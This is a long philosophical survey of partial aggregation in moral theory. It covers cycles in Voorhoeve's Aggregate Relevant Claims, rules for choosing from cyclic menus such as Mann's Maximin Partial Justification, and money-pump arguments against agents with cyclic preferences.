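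Her reply to Voorhoeve depends on why the weakest claims should drop out. His account offers an attractive explanation when there are only two options. Someone with a headache who understands that a stranger is dying ought to want the stranger to be helped first. We can expect the person with the headache to withdraw their claim, so the rescuer saves the stranger.

That explanation fails when there are three groups. If the people with headaches withdraw, the rescuer helps the people facing serious injury, not the dying person. But the claims of those facing serious injury don't take priority over the headaches, since in a direct choice between the two groups the rescuer should relieve the million headaches. Privitera concludes that we can't expect the people with headaches to withdraw, so we can't infer that the rescuer is required to help those facing serious injury.

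Van Gils, in a thesis on whether Scanlon's theory can accommodate partial aggregation, finds no satisfactory answer to this objection. According to Van Gils, the best response on Voorhoeve's behalf is to restrict the Relevance View to choices between two groups. This would protect the judgments about Life for Headaches and Legs for Arms, but it would greatly limit the view's use. Voorhoeve presents ARC as a guide for public health systems, which can nearly always spend their money in more than two ways.

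A defender could also appeal to respect, as Voorhoeve does. Instead of claiming that the people with headaches would agree to stand aside, the defender would say that the rescuer owes it to the dying person not to help them in her place. It then wouldn't matter who benefits when the people with headaches lose out. But this argument assumes that choosing the weaker claims always shows disrespect, and Mann describes a case in which it doesn't seem to.

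### A hopeless option that settles the choice

Mann's Case 4 offers another three rescues:

- Save one person's life.
- Spare 1,000 people a serious injury.
- Spare 999 people a serious injury and a million people a headache.

With the earlier strengths, the first option loses to the second by 10,000 to 100. It also loses to the third by 9,990 to 100, even though the headaches don't count against a life. That leaves the second and third. If they were the only options, the headaches would count, and the third would win by 109,990 to 10,000.

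Under global relevance, however, the first option makes the headaches irrelevant to the whole choice. The third option's total falls to 9,990, and the second wins with 10,000. A million people keep their headaches so that one more person can avoid an injury, only because you also had the option of saving a life, which you wouldn't have taken anyway. Mann thinks that once it is clear you won't save the life, the headaches should count when you choose between the other two groups.

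This objection is more damaging than the charge of inconsistency. In the running example, the pairwise verdicts form a cycle, so every rule that permits something has to be menu-dependent. Case 4 has no cycle. The third option beats both of the others, so a rule could choose it from every menu that includes it. The menu-dependence there comes entirely from testing claims globally.

The appeal to respect doesn't help much either. Mann grants that respect for the dying person might forbid giving headaches any weight when saving her is an option, but it seems at least as plausible that it only forbids weighing them against her. Someone who chooses the third option in Case 4 meets that weaker requirement, because the 999 injuries are enough to justify to her the choice not to save her life, and the headaches matter only in comparing the third option with the second.

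Mann doubts that a defender can keep global relevance and loosen the test so that the headaches count in Case 4, because the trouble comes from having one test for the whole menu. We want the headaches to count against the second option but not the first, and a global test can't do both. Discarding any option that loses to all the others before testing for relevance would remove the life and give the right answer in Case 4, but it fails if we add a fourth option, sparing a different million people a headache. The life beats this new option, so it stays in the menu and the headaches become irrelevant again. The rule then picks the 1,000 injuries, although the option with 999 injuries and a million headaches still beats all three others.

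### When it is unclear what someone's claim is

Voorhoeve's limit of two possible welfare levels per person is hard to keep once there are three or more options. Suppose you could leave me in perfect health, with a headache, or dead. If you leave me in perfect health, have you satisfied a claim to be saved from death or a claim to be spared a headache? Global relevance requires a single answer, because it tests each claim once for the whole menu. Mann argues that none of the obvious answers works.

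Her main example is Apocalyptic Life for Headaches. The numbers are welfare levels, where 0 is death, 99 is life with a headache and 100 is full health.

| Option | One person | Each of a million others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Without Option 3, this is Life for Headaches. If the strength of a claim is just the difference in welfare, the one person has a claim of 100 and each of the others has a claim of 1, and you should save the life. Adding an option in which everybody dies surely shouldn't change that.

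Suppose, though, that we measure each person's claim from the lowest level she could end up at. Option 3 puts that level at 0 for everyone. Option 1 then satisfies one claim of strength 100 and a million claims of strength 99, for a total of 99,000,100. Option 2 satisfies a million claims of strength 100, for a total of 100,000,000. These claims are all relevant because they are nearly equal in strength, so the rule selects Option 2, which lets someone die to cure headaches.

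One repair is to first remove any option that is worse for some people than an alternative and better for nobody. This eliminates Option 3 in the original case, but not after Mann adds one more person, whose life isn't in danger and who has a headache in Options 1 and 2 but not in Option 3. Option 3 is then better for someone, so it stays in the menu, and the rule again picks Option 2.

A defender might accept this result, arguing that the million others have their lives at stake when Option 3 is available. Mann replies that we can still ask why someone chose Option 2 rather than Option 1. Everyone in the larger group survives under both options, so the only reason to choose Option 2 is that it cures their headaches. Defenders of partial aggregation reject that justification in Life for Headaches.

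Another way to measure claims is in steps, from each possible level to the next one up. In Option 2, each of the million then has a claim of 99 to be alive with a headache and a separate claim of 1 to be rid of the headache. Option 1 also satisfies the claims of 99. The claims of 1 are irrelevant to the dying person's claim of 100, so Option 1 wins, as it should.

But claims measured in steps depend on how many steps there are. Mann imagines a choice among 101 options. In the first hundred, the million others have headaches and the one person is alive, at level 100 in the first option, 99 in the second, and so on down to 1. In the last option, she is dead and the others have no headaches. Her claim to be saved is now split into a hundred claims of strength 1. None of them is stronger than a claim to be rid of a headache, so the headache claims count, and they outweigh hers by 1,000,000 to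 100.

The remaining possibility is to measure from the top. Brown formulates the view in terms of harms, where a person's harm is how far she falls short of the best she could have had, and the aim is to minimize the total of relevant harms. This gives the right answer in Apocalyptic Life for Headaches, because the headaches in Option 1 are harms of 1 and don't count against a harm of 100. Mann's counterexample has three different options:

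| Option | One person | Each of a million others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.99999 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |

With Option 3 available, the one person's best possible level is 100, so she suffers a harm of 90.00001 in Option 1 and 90 in Option 2. Each of the others suffers a harm of 10 in Option 2, which is irrelevant at a threshold of 0.2, and a harm of 100 in Option 3. The rule therefore selects Option 2. Compared with Option 1, a million people each lose 10 points and one person gains a hundred-thousandth of a point.

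Mann doesn't think any other global definition of a claim will avoid counterexamples like these, but she doesn't prove it. Harney and Khawaja (2022) examine Michael Otsuka's proposal, which they call the Weakening View, that a person's claim against losing welfare relative to one outcome gets weaker if other outcomes are available in which she would have had even less. This looks promising for Apocalyptic Life for Headaches, because the million people can complain less about the headaches in Option 1 if they might have died. But Harney and Khawaja find problems with it and develop an alternative, the Combining View, on which each person has an overall claim.

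Pairwise relevance avoids the ambiguity, because a person can have at most two welfare levels when you compare two options. In Apocalyptic Life for Headaches, Options 1 and 2 both beat Option 3, and Option 1 beats Option 2 for the same reason as in the original Life for Headaches. Option 1 is therefore undefeated, meaning no other option beats it in a pairwise comparison. Case 4 also has a single undefeated option, as do Mann's other two ambiguous cases, where it is the intuitively right one.

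These are strong reasons to prefer pairwise relevance wherever it leaves an option undefeated. In Expanded Life for Headaches, every option is defeated under pairwise relevance, while global relevance at least supports sparing the 100 people a serious injury, a verdict Mann herself accepts.

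## Which option should be chosen when every option loses to another?

The simplest way to turn pairwise verdicts into a choice is to pick an undefeated option. This is the standard approach in social choice theory. Mann thinks it fits naturally with the idea that a reason to choose an option is always a reason to choose it over some particular alternative. If you pick an undefeated option, nobody can point to another that you had more reason to choose.

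But when the menu is A (one life), B (100 serious injuries) and C (a million headaches), each option loses to another, so this rule permits none of them. It also rules out doing nothing, which satisfies no claims and so loses to all three.

### Rules that look only at wins and losses

Brown proposes transitive closure maximization, a rule that always permits at least one option. It starts with the pairwise verdicts that one option is at least as choiceworthy as another, then adds just enough verdicts to make the relation transitive. You may choose any option that the resulting verdicts rank at least as high as every other. An option qualifies if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to each of the others. Here, A beats C and C beats B, so A counts as at least as choiceworthy as B, even though B beats A directly. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so all three options rank equally and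 you may choose any of them, including the headaches.

Brown defends this result on the grounds that the three options seem morally on a par, since each beats one alternative and loses to another. Mann replies that curing the headaches seems just as wrong here as in the original Life for Headaches. A rule that permits it contradicts one of the judgments that made partial aggregation attractive.

Another rule permits every option in the Schwartz set, named after the philosopher Thomas Schwartz. This set is the smallest group of options such that nothing outside the group beats anything inside it. (If there are several such groups, the Schwartz set includes them all.) A group containing A must also contain B, which beats A, and therefore C, which beats B. So the Schwartz set is the whole menu, and the rule also permits the headaches.

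The two rules can give different verdicts when options tie. Mann describes a pattern in which a fourth option ties with A and loses to B and C. With the claim strengths used so far (100 for a death, 10 for a serious injury and 0.1 for a headache), option D could spare only ten of B's hundred people a serious injury. D ties with A at 100 each, so Brown's rule permits D because a chain runs from D through A to C and B. The Schwartz set excludes D because D beats no other option.

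The Schwartz set is only slightly better at excluding options like this. If D spares eleven of the hundred people instead of ten, it beats A by 110 to 100 and joins the cycle. Both rules then permit you to help only eleven injured people when you could have helped all hundred, even though leaving out the other 89 benefits nobody. First removing options that are worse for some people and better for no one would exclude D here. But if the eleven were different people from the hundred, that step wouldn't remove D, and both rules would still permit it. In either version, it's hard to believe that D and B are on a par.

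Mann points out that no rule based only on pairwise rankings can single out an option from a three-way cycle. If you rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the pattern of wins and losses stays the same, so such a rule must treat all three alike. An impartial rule ought to do that in the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Cleo, because the three outcomes differ only in who gets which level of welfare. But a death, a hundred injuries and a million headaches differ in more than who suffers them, so impartiality does not require treating them alike.

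### How bad is each defeat?

Mann suggests looking at how each option loses. Suppose three boxers fight each other in pairs, and each wins once and loses once. If one lost by a knockout and the other two lost on points, the knockout seems to count more against the boxer who suffered it. The judges can take this into account without having all three boxers fight at once.

One way to measure a defeat is by its margin. B beats A by 900, C beats B by 99,000, and A beats C by 100. If you choose the option with the narrowest defeat, you choose C and cure the headaches.

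Mann rejects this rule because it doesn't capture what is bad about C's defeat. Headaches count for nothing against a death, so C's margin of defeat is just the strength of the claims in A, however many headaches there are. The rule favors C in the original case only because A saves a single person. If A saved six, C would lose by 600 and A by only 400, so the rule would choose A.

A proportional measure instead gives A the narrowest defeat, so you should save the life. A has 10 percent of the winning total when it loses to B, B has 1 percent when it loses to C, and C has 0 percent when it loses to A. But under this measure the number of headaches can decide between the life and the injuries. With 50,000 headaches instead of a million, C still beats B, but B has 20 percent of the winning total, so the rule selects B. It is hard to see why extra headaches, which can't themselves win, should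 make it right to save the life rather than prevent the injuries.

### Maximin Partial Justification

Mann's own rule assesses a losing option by the claims that still count in its favour, regardless of the winner's total. Mann calls these claims the option's partial justification. If you choose A, you can tell the injured people that you saved a life, which is a reason that counts, though not enough to justify choosing A over B. If you choose C, you have nothing to say to the dying person, because headaches provide no reason at all against saving a life.

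The full rule, Maximin Partial Justification, has five steps:

1. If any option is undefeated, choose it, or choose any one of them if there are several.
2. Otherwise, keep only the options in the Schwartz set.
3. Compare each remaining option with every remaining option that beats it. For each comparison, add up the strengths of the losing option's claims that are relevant to the winner.
4. Take the smallest of these totals for each option.
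5. Choose the option whose smallest total is largest.

In the running example, each option loses only once, so there is just one total for each:

| Option | Loses to | Claims that still count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | One life | 100 |
| B | C | 100 serious injuries | 1,000 |
| C | A | None | 0 |

B has the largest total, so you should spare the 100 people a serious injury.

In longer cycles, an option can lose to several others, and its partial justification may vary. Mann's example, Very Expanded Life for Headaches, has five options. If each option helps different people, the totals are:

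| Option | Loses to | Totals | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life | 100 injuries; 200 injuries | 100; 100 | 100 |
| Prevent 100 injuries | 200 injuries; 1 million headaches; 2 million headaches | 1,000 each time | 1,000 |
| Prevent 200 injuries | 1 million headaches; 2 million headaches | 2,000 each time | 2,000 |
| Cure 1 million headaches | 2 million headaches; one life | 100,000; 0 | 0 |
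| Cure 2 million headaches | One life | 0 | 0 |

The rule selects preventing the 200 injuries, as it should if preventing 100 was right in the smaller case. The example also shows why Mann uses the smallest total. If she used the largest, curing one million headaches would win with a total of 100,000. Curing two million would score 0, because it loses only to saving the life. Mann thinks that if you can say nothing for an option against saving the life, it doesn't help that you can say something for it against another option.

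If you add a sixth option that spares one person a headache, it beats none of the other five. The second step removes it, and the choice stays the same.

### Does this bring back a score for the whole menu?

Global relevance also selects B in the running example and the 200 injuries in the longer one. Apart from ties, the two rules always agree within the limits Voorhoeve sets for ARC, provided that the groups don't overlap. Within those limits, each option's claims are either all relevant to the strongest claim competing with them or all irrelevant to it. Relevant claims count against every rival, so the option keeps its full total in every defeat. If the claims are irrelevant, the option scores 0 against the option with the strongest claim. Both rules therefore choose the largest total among the options whose claims are relevant.

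This gives some force to an objection that Mann considers. She rejects global relevance because it gives each option a single value for the whole menu, but her own rule also seems to end by giving each option a single number and choosing the highest. She answers that each number comes from a contest between two options, just as a boxer's worst defeat is a fact about one fight. Having all the boxers fight at once would be a different way of finding a champion.

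Mann's rule and global relevance can select different options outside Voorhoeve's limits. In her Case 4, preventing 999 injuries and a million headaches beats both rivals, so her rule selects that option at the first step, whereas global relevance selects preventing the 1,000 injuries. Her rule also avoids the ambiguity about what someone's claim is, because it always compares options in pairs.

Another version of the objection is that the rule shouldn't compare the reasons for choosing B over C with the reasons for choosing A over B, because each set of reasons has force only in its own comparison. Mann accepts that we don't ordinarily weigh such reasons against each other, but she sees no barrier to comparing their strength. The Relevance View already measures everyone's welfare on a common scale, so the totals are in the same units.

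That is a good answer about measurement, but it doesn't answer Privitera's question of why the people with headaches should stand aside. Mann's rule gives them a reason, which is that the case for B against C is stronger than the case for C against A. But by her own account, the case for B is not strong enough to justify choosing it over C. Her rule therefore identifies the option that is easiest to defend. Someone who thinks that every choice from a cycle wrongs somebody could accept that ranking without agreeing that B is permissible.

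In her doctoral thesis, Mann (2026) still favours the pairwise account of reasons. She argues that defenders of the Relevance View must accept this account if their view is to give plausible guidance when there are more than two options. She also develops a rule for choosing between different possible future populations, in which relevance limits how far the wellbeing of possible people adds up.

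### Proposals designed for two groups

Some other versions of partial aggregation are designed for comparing two mixed groups, and they leave the cycle in place. *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (Van Gils, 2019) describes one called Sequential Claims-Matching. You start with the strongest claims and match them against relevant claims of equal total weight on the other side. You then set the matched claims aside and repeat with the remaining claims until only one side has unmatched claims or the strongest remaining claim has no adequate match.

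With the same strengths as before, ten injuries match the life, which leaves 90 unmatched, so B beats A. 10,000 headaches match the 100 injuries, which leaves 990,000 unmatched, so C beats B. No number of headaches can match a life, so A beats C. The procedure helps with mixed groups, but these groups are uniform, so it gives the same verdicts as ARC.

Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, combines a similar balancing procedure with a veto. A person with a strong claim can veto considering any type of claim that is irrelevant to hers, if considering it would leave her own claim unmet. Steuwer sets aside the objections about transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, but we can still apply the veto to a larger menu. In Case 4, ignoring the headaches would not lead you to save the dying person, so she would have no veto. The headaches would count, and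 the option that includes them would win, which seems right. But she would also have no veto in the running example, because ignoring the headaches leads to B rather than A. The headaches would still count against the injuries, and the cycle would remain.

Another approach is to recalculate the strength of each claim for the whole menu. *How to Assess Claims in Multiple-Option Choice Sets* (Harney and Khawaja 2022) proposes the Combining View, which compares a person's welfare under one option with her welfare under each alternative. In the simplest version, her overall claim for or against that option is the sum of her gains minus the sum of her losses. The paper leaves open how to weigh different people's overall claims against each other, and says the view is compatible with partial aggregation.

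In the running example, combining claims in this way doubles them to 200, 20 and 0.2, and applying ARC to the results selects B. But the combination gives the wrong answer in Apocalyptic Life for Headaches. Option 1 saves one person and leaves a million others with headaches, Option 2 lets the one person die and cures the headaches, and in Option 3 everyone dies. The one person has an overall claim of 200 in favour of Option 1. Each of the others has a claim of 98 in favour of Option 1 and a claim of 101 in favour of Option 2. The totals are 98,000,200 for Option 1 and 101,000,000 for Option 2, so you would let someone die to cure headaches. Harney and Khawaja assume, for simplicity, that there is reason to satisfy the strongest overall claim. That selects Option 1, but without adding different people's claims together.

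### Would it help to consider only two options at a time?

Van Gils suspects that partial aggregation can't handle three or more groups because it relies on comparing claims in pairs. But *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) uses a case involving uncertainty to show that the cycle can cause problems even if you apply the view only to choices between two groups.

You are on a ship carrying medicine, and people on three islands need it. One person on the first island will otherwise die, 1,000 people on the second will each lose an arm, and a million on the third will each lose a finger. Suppose the arms outweigh the death, the fingers outweigh the arms, and the fingers don't count against the death. In thick fog, you know only that you are in one of three equally likely positions:

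| Closer island | More remote island | Better choice in a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Arms | Arms |
| Arms | Fingers | Fingers |
| Fingers | Death | Death |

In each of these positions, the third island is out of reach. People on the more remote island would also suffer a stressful delay before you reached them, but not enough to change the verdict. So under partial aggregation, you should head for the more remote island wherever you are. If one choice is right in every situation, it seems you should make it even if you don't know which situation you are in.

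But every islander has a one-in-three chance of being saved whichever policy you follow, and heading for the closer island would spare them the delay, so everyone on all three islands would prefer that you do so. Although you have only two options, the cycle has led you to choose the one that gives everyone worse prospects.

Kowalczyk describes two ways for a defender to respond. On an ex ante version of the view, you compare what each person can expect before the fog lifts, and you should go to the closer island. On an ex post version, you work out the relevant harms in each possible situation and then average them, and you should go to the more remote one. The first version requires a choice you know partial aggregation would reject if you could see where you were. The second requires you to act against the interests of everyone affected, given what they know. Restricting the view to two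 options therefore avoids a choice among A, B and C at once, but the cyclic verdicts still affect what you should do.

### The rules compared

Any option a rule permits from a cycle would lose to another option in a direct choice. So a rule that follows the pairwise verdicts when there are only two options cannot both always permit something and satisfy contraction consistency.

| Rule | Choice from A, B and C | Always permits something? | Satisfies contraction consistency? |
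|---|---|---|---|
| Undefeated options only | None | No | Yes |
| Transitive closure (Brown) | A, B or C | Yes | No |
| Schwartz set | A, B or C | Yes | No |
| Narrowest defeat by margin | C | Yes | No |
| Narrowest defeat by proportion | A | Yes | No |
| Maximin Partial Justification (Mann) | B | Yes | No |
| Global relevance (Voorhoeve) | B | Yes | No |

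## Can an agent that follows the rule be turned into a money pump?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards than when it began. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first example, from 1955. You have an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, but could instead take an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. You would give up $500 in salary for the next more prestigious post, but not $1,000 to go from assistant to full professor. So you pay the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to get the full professorship back, which leaves you with your original offer and $60 less.

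The same thing can happen to someone who applies Aggregate Relevant Claims to two options at a time. Suppose a rescuer is about to carry out A, which saves one life. Before she sets off, somebody offers her three swaps:

1. She can swap A for B, which spares 100 people a serious injury. B wins by 1,000 to 100.
2. She can swap B for C, which spares a million people a headache. C wins by 100,000 to 1,000.
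3. She can swap C for A, but a bystander will get a pinprick. A wins by 100 to 0, because neither headaches nor pinpricks count against a death.

The rescuer is back with A, but the bystander now has a pinprick. This is a loss by ARC's own standard. In a choice between A with the pinprick and A without it, only the bystander has a claim, so the rescuer should choose A without it.

The swaps have to come before any of the rescues. If she carried out B on Monday, C on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, everyone would get help and nothing would be lost. A commenter in the forum discussion *A confusion about preference orderings* makes a similar point about someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays. He pays a dollar to change shirts every Saturday and Monday, but each time he gets the shirt he wants for that day. To pump him, you would need a cycle in his preferences about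 what to wear on a single day.

### A loss of 999 lives

The same rule can lead to a much larger loss than a pinprick. Suppose the rescuer starts with a plan to save 1,000 lives, and the claim strengths and relevance threshold are the same as before.

| Swap | Total for what she gives up | Total for what she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives for 20,000 injuries | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 20,000 injuries for 10 million headaches | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
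| 10 million headaches for one of the original 1,000 lives | 0 | 100 |

ARC requires each swap, considered on its own. At the end, the rescuer saves one person she was going to save anyway and the other 999 die, so nobody is better off than under her original plan. This result follows from the rule and the invented strengths alone.

The loss is so large because a single life outweighs any number of headaches. The rescuer must therefore accept the last swap however much she gave up to reach the headache option. She would even have to swap that option for saving one person's arm. An arm claim of strength 30 makes headaches irrelevant, so the arm wins by 30 to 0, and all 1,000 people die.

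### An agent that looks ahead

The usual objection to a money pump is that a sensible agent would foresee it. If the rescuer doesn't know about the later offers, her loss may show only that the other person knew more than she did. So suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and that the series ends as soon as she refuses one. She can then use backward induction, working out what she would do at the last offer and using that prediction to decide about the earlier ones.

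1. At the third offer, she would have the headaches and could swap them for one life. She would accept.
2. At the second offer, she would have the injuries. Accepting the headaches would therefore lead to saving one life, while refusing would leave her with the injuries. The injuries beat one life by 200,000 to 100, so she would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to preventing the injuries, and refusing leaves her with the 1,000 lives. The injuries win by 200,000 to 100,000, so she accepts.

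She swaps once and then stops. She has given up 1,000 lives to prevent 20,000 injuries, but ARC requires that in a direct choice too. The same reasoning lets her avoid the money pump in the pinprick version, where she ends up with B.

Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* that this holds for any number of options and rounds, as long as the first refusal ends the series. Such an agent correctly predicts where the first trade will lead, so it makes that trade only if it prefers the result to what it has. It therefore can't end up with something it likes less than its starting point.

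### Pumps that catch an agent with foresight

Rabinowicz also found a way around this defence, which is to repeat any offer the agent refuses. Suppose the rescuer will get exactly three offers. If she accepts one, the next offer is the next swap in the table, and if she refuses, she gets the same offer again. She ends up with the 1,000 lives if she accepts none, the injuries if she accepts one, the headaches if she accepts two, and one life if she accepts all three.

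At the last stage, she accepts whatever swap is on offer, because the new option always beats the one she has. At the second stage, if she already has the injuries, accepting leads to one life and refusing leads to the headaches, so she accepts. If she still has the 1,000 lives, accepting leads to the headaches and refusing leads to the injuries, so she accepts again. At the first stage, then, accepting leads to one life and refusing leads to the headaches, so she accepts. She makes all three swaps and loses 999 lives, even though she predicted every step.

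Critics of backward induction would question the rescuer's prediction of what she would do after refusing the first offer. According to the argument, refusing it is irrational. If she had just acted irrationally, she might have good reason to doubt that she would act rationally afterwards.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this difficulty with what they call the Upfront Money Pump. Applied to the same case, it lets the rescuer keep the 1,000 lives until she accepts an offer, and accepting any offer ends the series:

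1. The first offer is to save only one of the 1,000 people.
2. If she refuses, the second offer is to cure the 10 million headaches instead of saving the 1,000.
3. If she refuses again, the third offer is to prevent the 20,000 injuries instead of saving the 1,000.

At the third offer, she would take the injuries. The second offer is therefore a choice between the headaches and the injuries, and she would take the headaches. The first is then a choice between one life and the headaches, and she takes the one life. She gives up 999 people immediately and gets nothing in return. If she hadn't looked ahead, she would have refused the first two offers and accepted the third.

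By backward induction, she should accept the offer at every stage. Accepting ends the series, so she can reach a later stage only by choosing irrationally, and the argument shouldn't assume that she would still be rational there. It only needs to assume that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, as long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first two offers. Then she would take the injuries at the third, which makes it irrational to refuse the headaches at the second. This contradicts the supposition, so if refusing the first offer is rational, she will take the headaches at the second. But one life beats the headaches, so refusing the first offer can't be rational.

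Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show how to extract a million dollars from an agent whose cyclic preferences persist despite small differences in price. They add offers to the series, each costing a cent less than the one before, and the agent pays the full amount at the first offer. An agent that follows ARC can lose a very large amount in one pass through the cycle.

### Can the agent stick to a plan?

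All these pumps rely on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, and not on earlier plans or lost opportunities. The forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this rules out an obvious strategy. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions on a pizza could look at the whole series of trades, see that it is a pump, and refuse.

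If the rescuer refuses every offer in the Upfront pump, she saves the 1,000 people. But under ARC she should accept the third offer and prevent the 20,000 injuries instead, and by then nobody can exploit her. A plan to refuse the first two offers and accept the third would fit ARC better. It departs from the pairwise verdicts only at the second offer, where she declines to prevent the headaches so that she can prevent the injuries later.

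The philosopher Edward McClennen calls agents who carry out such plans resolute. A resolute agent picks the best result the series could lead to and then follows a path to it. Rabinowicz points out that this works only if there is a best result. He calls a cycle benign if at least one of its members is worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. Under global relevance or Mann's rule, the cycle of A, B and C is benign because both rules select B. If the rescuer may choose only undefeated options, the cycle is vicious and she has no plan to follow.

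Gustafsson considers several accounts of how a resolute agent manages to stick to its plan, and he rejects them all as replies to the argument:

- If the agent follows the plan although it would now prefer to deviate, it is acting against its own preferences, which he thinks is irrational.
- If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it has given up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticise.
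- If adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate, it has an extra option that was not part of the original problem.
- If it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is giving weight to a past decision after the reasons for that decision have gone.

Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resolute choice. He thinks that a resolute agent still makes a real decision at each step, and that the ability to control one's later choices is often useful, but he denies that rationality requires it. He compares an agent at different times to a married couple who share their money but decide separately how to spend it. A clever trader can exploit the couple even if both spouses are rational.

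An agent can also defend itself against money pumps by remembering which options it has turned down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes that agents whose preferences have gaps should never choose anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but can't compare either of them with B. It might swap A for B and then B for the worse version of A. Thornley's policy makes it refuse the second swap, which doesn't go against its preferences because it doesn't prefer the worse version of A to B.

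The policy also protects the rescuer in the standard pump. Once she has given up the 1,000 lives for the injuries, she may not take the headaches, because they lose to the lives. But this goes against her pairwise verdict that the headaches beat the injuries. Thornley's proof that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and those of an agent who follows ARC are not.

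If the offers are repeated, she can even run out of permitted choices. Suppose she accepts the injuries at the first stage and refuses the headaches at the second. At the third stage, she may not take the headaches, because she gave up the lives, and she may not keep the injuries, because she turned down the headaches. She can avoid this by waiting until the second stage to accept the injuries. But when preferences are cyclic, a way to avoid the problem is not guaranteed to exist.

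*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) takes a different approach, self-regulation. As Gustafsson describes it, the agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead to a result it wouldn't have picked from all those available at the start. A rescuer choosing from all the results in the Upfront pump wouldn't pick saving one life over saving 1,000, so she refuses the first offer.

Gustafsson replies that his argument against refusing still applies to her. According to Gustafsson, one of Ahmed's answers is that such agents avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to his question, which is whether the preferences are rational, but avoiding exploitation matters to anyone worried about the 999 people.

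Gustafsson also has a pump that works against self-regulation, and the rescuer's case can be adapted to fit it. Suppose a random draw will send her to A, B or C with equal chances. After the draw, somebody will offer her the option that beats the one she drew, but with two pinpricks for bystanders. She will accept, so she faces an equal chance of each rescue, with two pinpricks. Before the draw, she can instead accept one pinprick to prevent the later offer. She would rather have the draw without any pinpricks, but she knows she would then accept the offer. Self-regulation can't exclude either of the remaining results, since she wouldn't have picked either at the start. So she accepts one pinprick for a draw she could have had without any.

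In Kowalczyk's case of the ship in fog, a swap also seems right whichever situation you are in, but accepting it in every situation makes everyone's prospects worse. Voorhoeve's ARC applies only when outcomes are certain, so applying it to either case requires extending it to risk.

### What counts as the menu?

In most of these pumps, the rescuer compares two results at a time. Under global relevance, the rescuer instead tests each claim against the whole menu, so we need to know which options are on the menu when offers arrive one after another.

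Suppose the menu contains every option in the series, including those the rescuer has already given up. The strongest claim at stake is then always a claim to be saved from death, so the headaches never count. The totals are 200,000 for the injuries, 100,000 for the 1,000 lives, 100 for the one life and 0 for the headaches. These totals stay the same throughout the series, so the rescuer has an ordinary ranking of the options. Once she can prevent the injuries, she refuses to switch to another option, and the pump fails.

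If the menu is only the current offer, the standard pump works as before. A third possibility is that the menu contains every result she can still reach. She then aims for the best of these at each stage, without predicting whether she will change her mind later. The table shows what she ends up with in each case, and also if she compares predicted results in pairs.

| Series of offers | Current offer only | Predicted results in pairs | Everything still reachable | Whole series |
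|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One life | Injuries | Injuries | Injuries |
| Repeated offers | One life | One life | Injuries or headaches | Injuries |
| Upfront | Injuries | One life | Injuries | Injuries |

So whether someone can exploit an agent that follows ARC depends on how we define the menu. In these examples, global relevance never leads to the loss of 999 lives if the menu includes everything the rescuer can still reach. But global relevance doesn't always let her keep to her plan. With repeated offers, she might take the injuries at the first stage and refuse the headaches at the second. At the third stage, only the injuries and headaches are left. No life is at stake any more, so the headaches count and she switches to them.

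Mann's rule gives the same results in the last two columns, but the more permissive rules do worse. The Schwartz set and Brown's transitive closure rule both allow the rescuer to choose one life from the full menu, when she could have saved that person and 999 others. One life beats the headaches, the headaches beat the injuries, and the injuries beat the 1,000 lives, so all four options belong to the same cycle. Gustafsson notes that a rule of Schwartz's has a corresponding problem, because it permits an agent to pay for what it could have had for free. Under these rules, the rescuer can make the same loss in a single choice. Preventing this would require removing options that are worse for some people and better for no one before applying the rules.

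On Voorhoeve's account, a dying person's claim no longer makes the headaches irrelevant if she is beyond help. But if the menu is the whole series, people whom the rescuer can no longer save still make the headaches irrelevant. A defender of this choice of menu would have to explain why it matters whether the rescuer gave these people up herself or a storm put them out of reach.

Voorhoeve's appeal to respect suggests an answer. If the rescuer gives up the chance to save 1,000 lives in order to prevent injuries, and then gives up preventing the injuries in order to cure headaches, she has let 1,000 people die and only cured headaches. ARC forbids her to do this in a single step because it would be disrespectful to the people who die. Doing it in two steps seems no less disrespectful.

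Gustafsson would probably say that she is giving weight to a sunk cost. He allows two outcomes to count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he thinks it is irrational to care about lost opportunities for their own sake. But he accepts that fairness can make a difference. If a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, he treats a child getting it fairly and the same child getting it unfairly as different outcomes. Disrespect for the dying seems at least as good a reason to distinguish two outcomes. If it is, curing headaches after abandoning 1,000 people is a different option from curing headaches when no life was ever at stake, and the swaps no longer involve the options that the pairwise verdicts compare. Voorhoeve uses the same relabelling to defend ARC against the charge of inconsistency, and it protects the agent by removing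 the cycle.

Even a rescuer who remembers everything is vulnerable if new offers take her by surprise. Suppose she is about to prevent the 20,000 injuries when somebody offers to let her prevent the 10 million headaches instead. No life is at stake, so the headaches count and she accepts. Then she gets a chance to save one person's life. The headaches are now irrelevant, so she switches to saving the life. Finally, somebody offers to let her prevent 100 of the original 20,000 injuries instead. Preventing them beats saving the life by 1,000 to 100, so she accepts. She ends up preventing 19,900 fewer injuries than she was going to at the start, although she treated every option she knew about as part of the menu.

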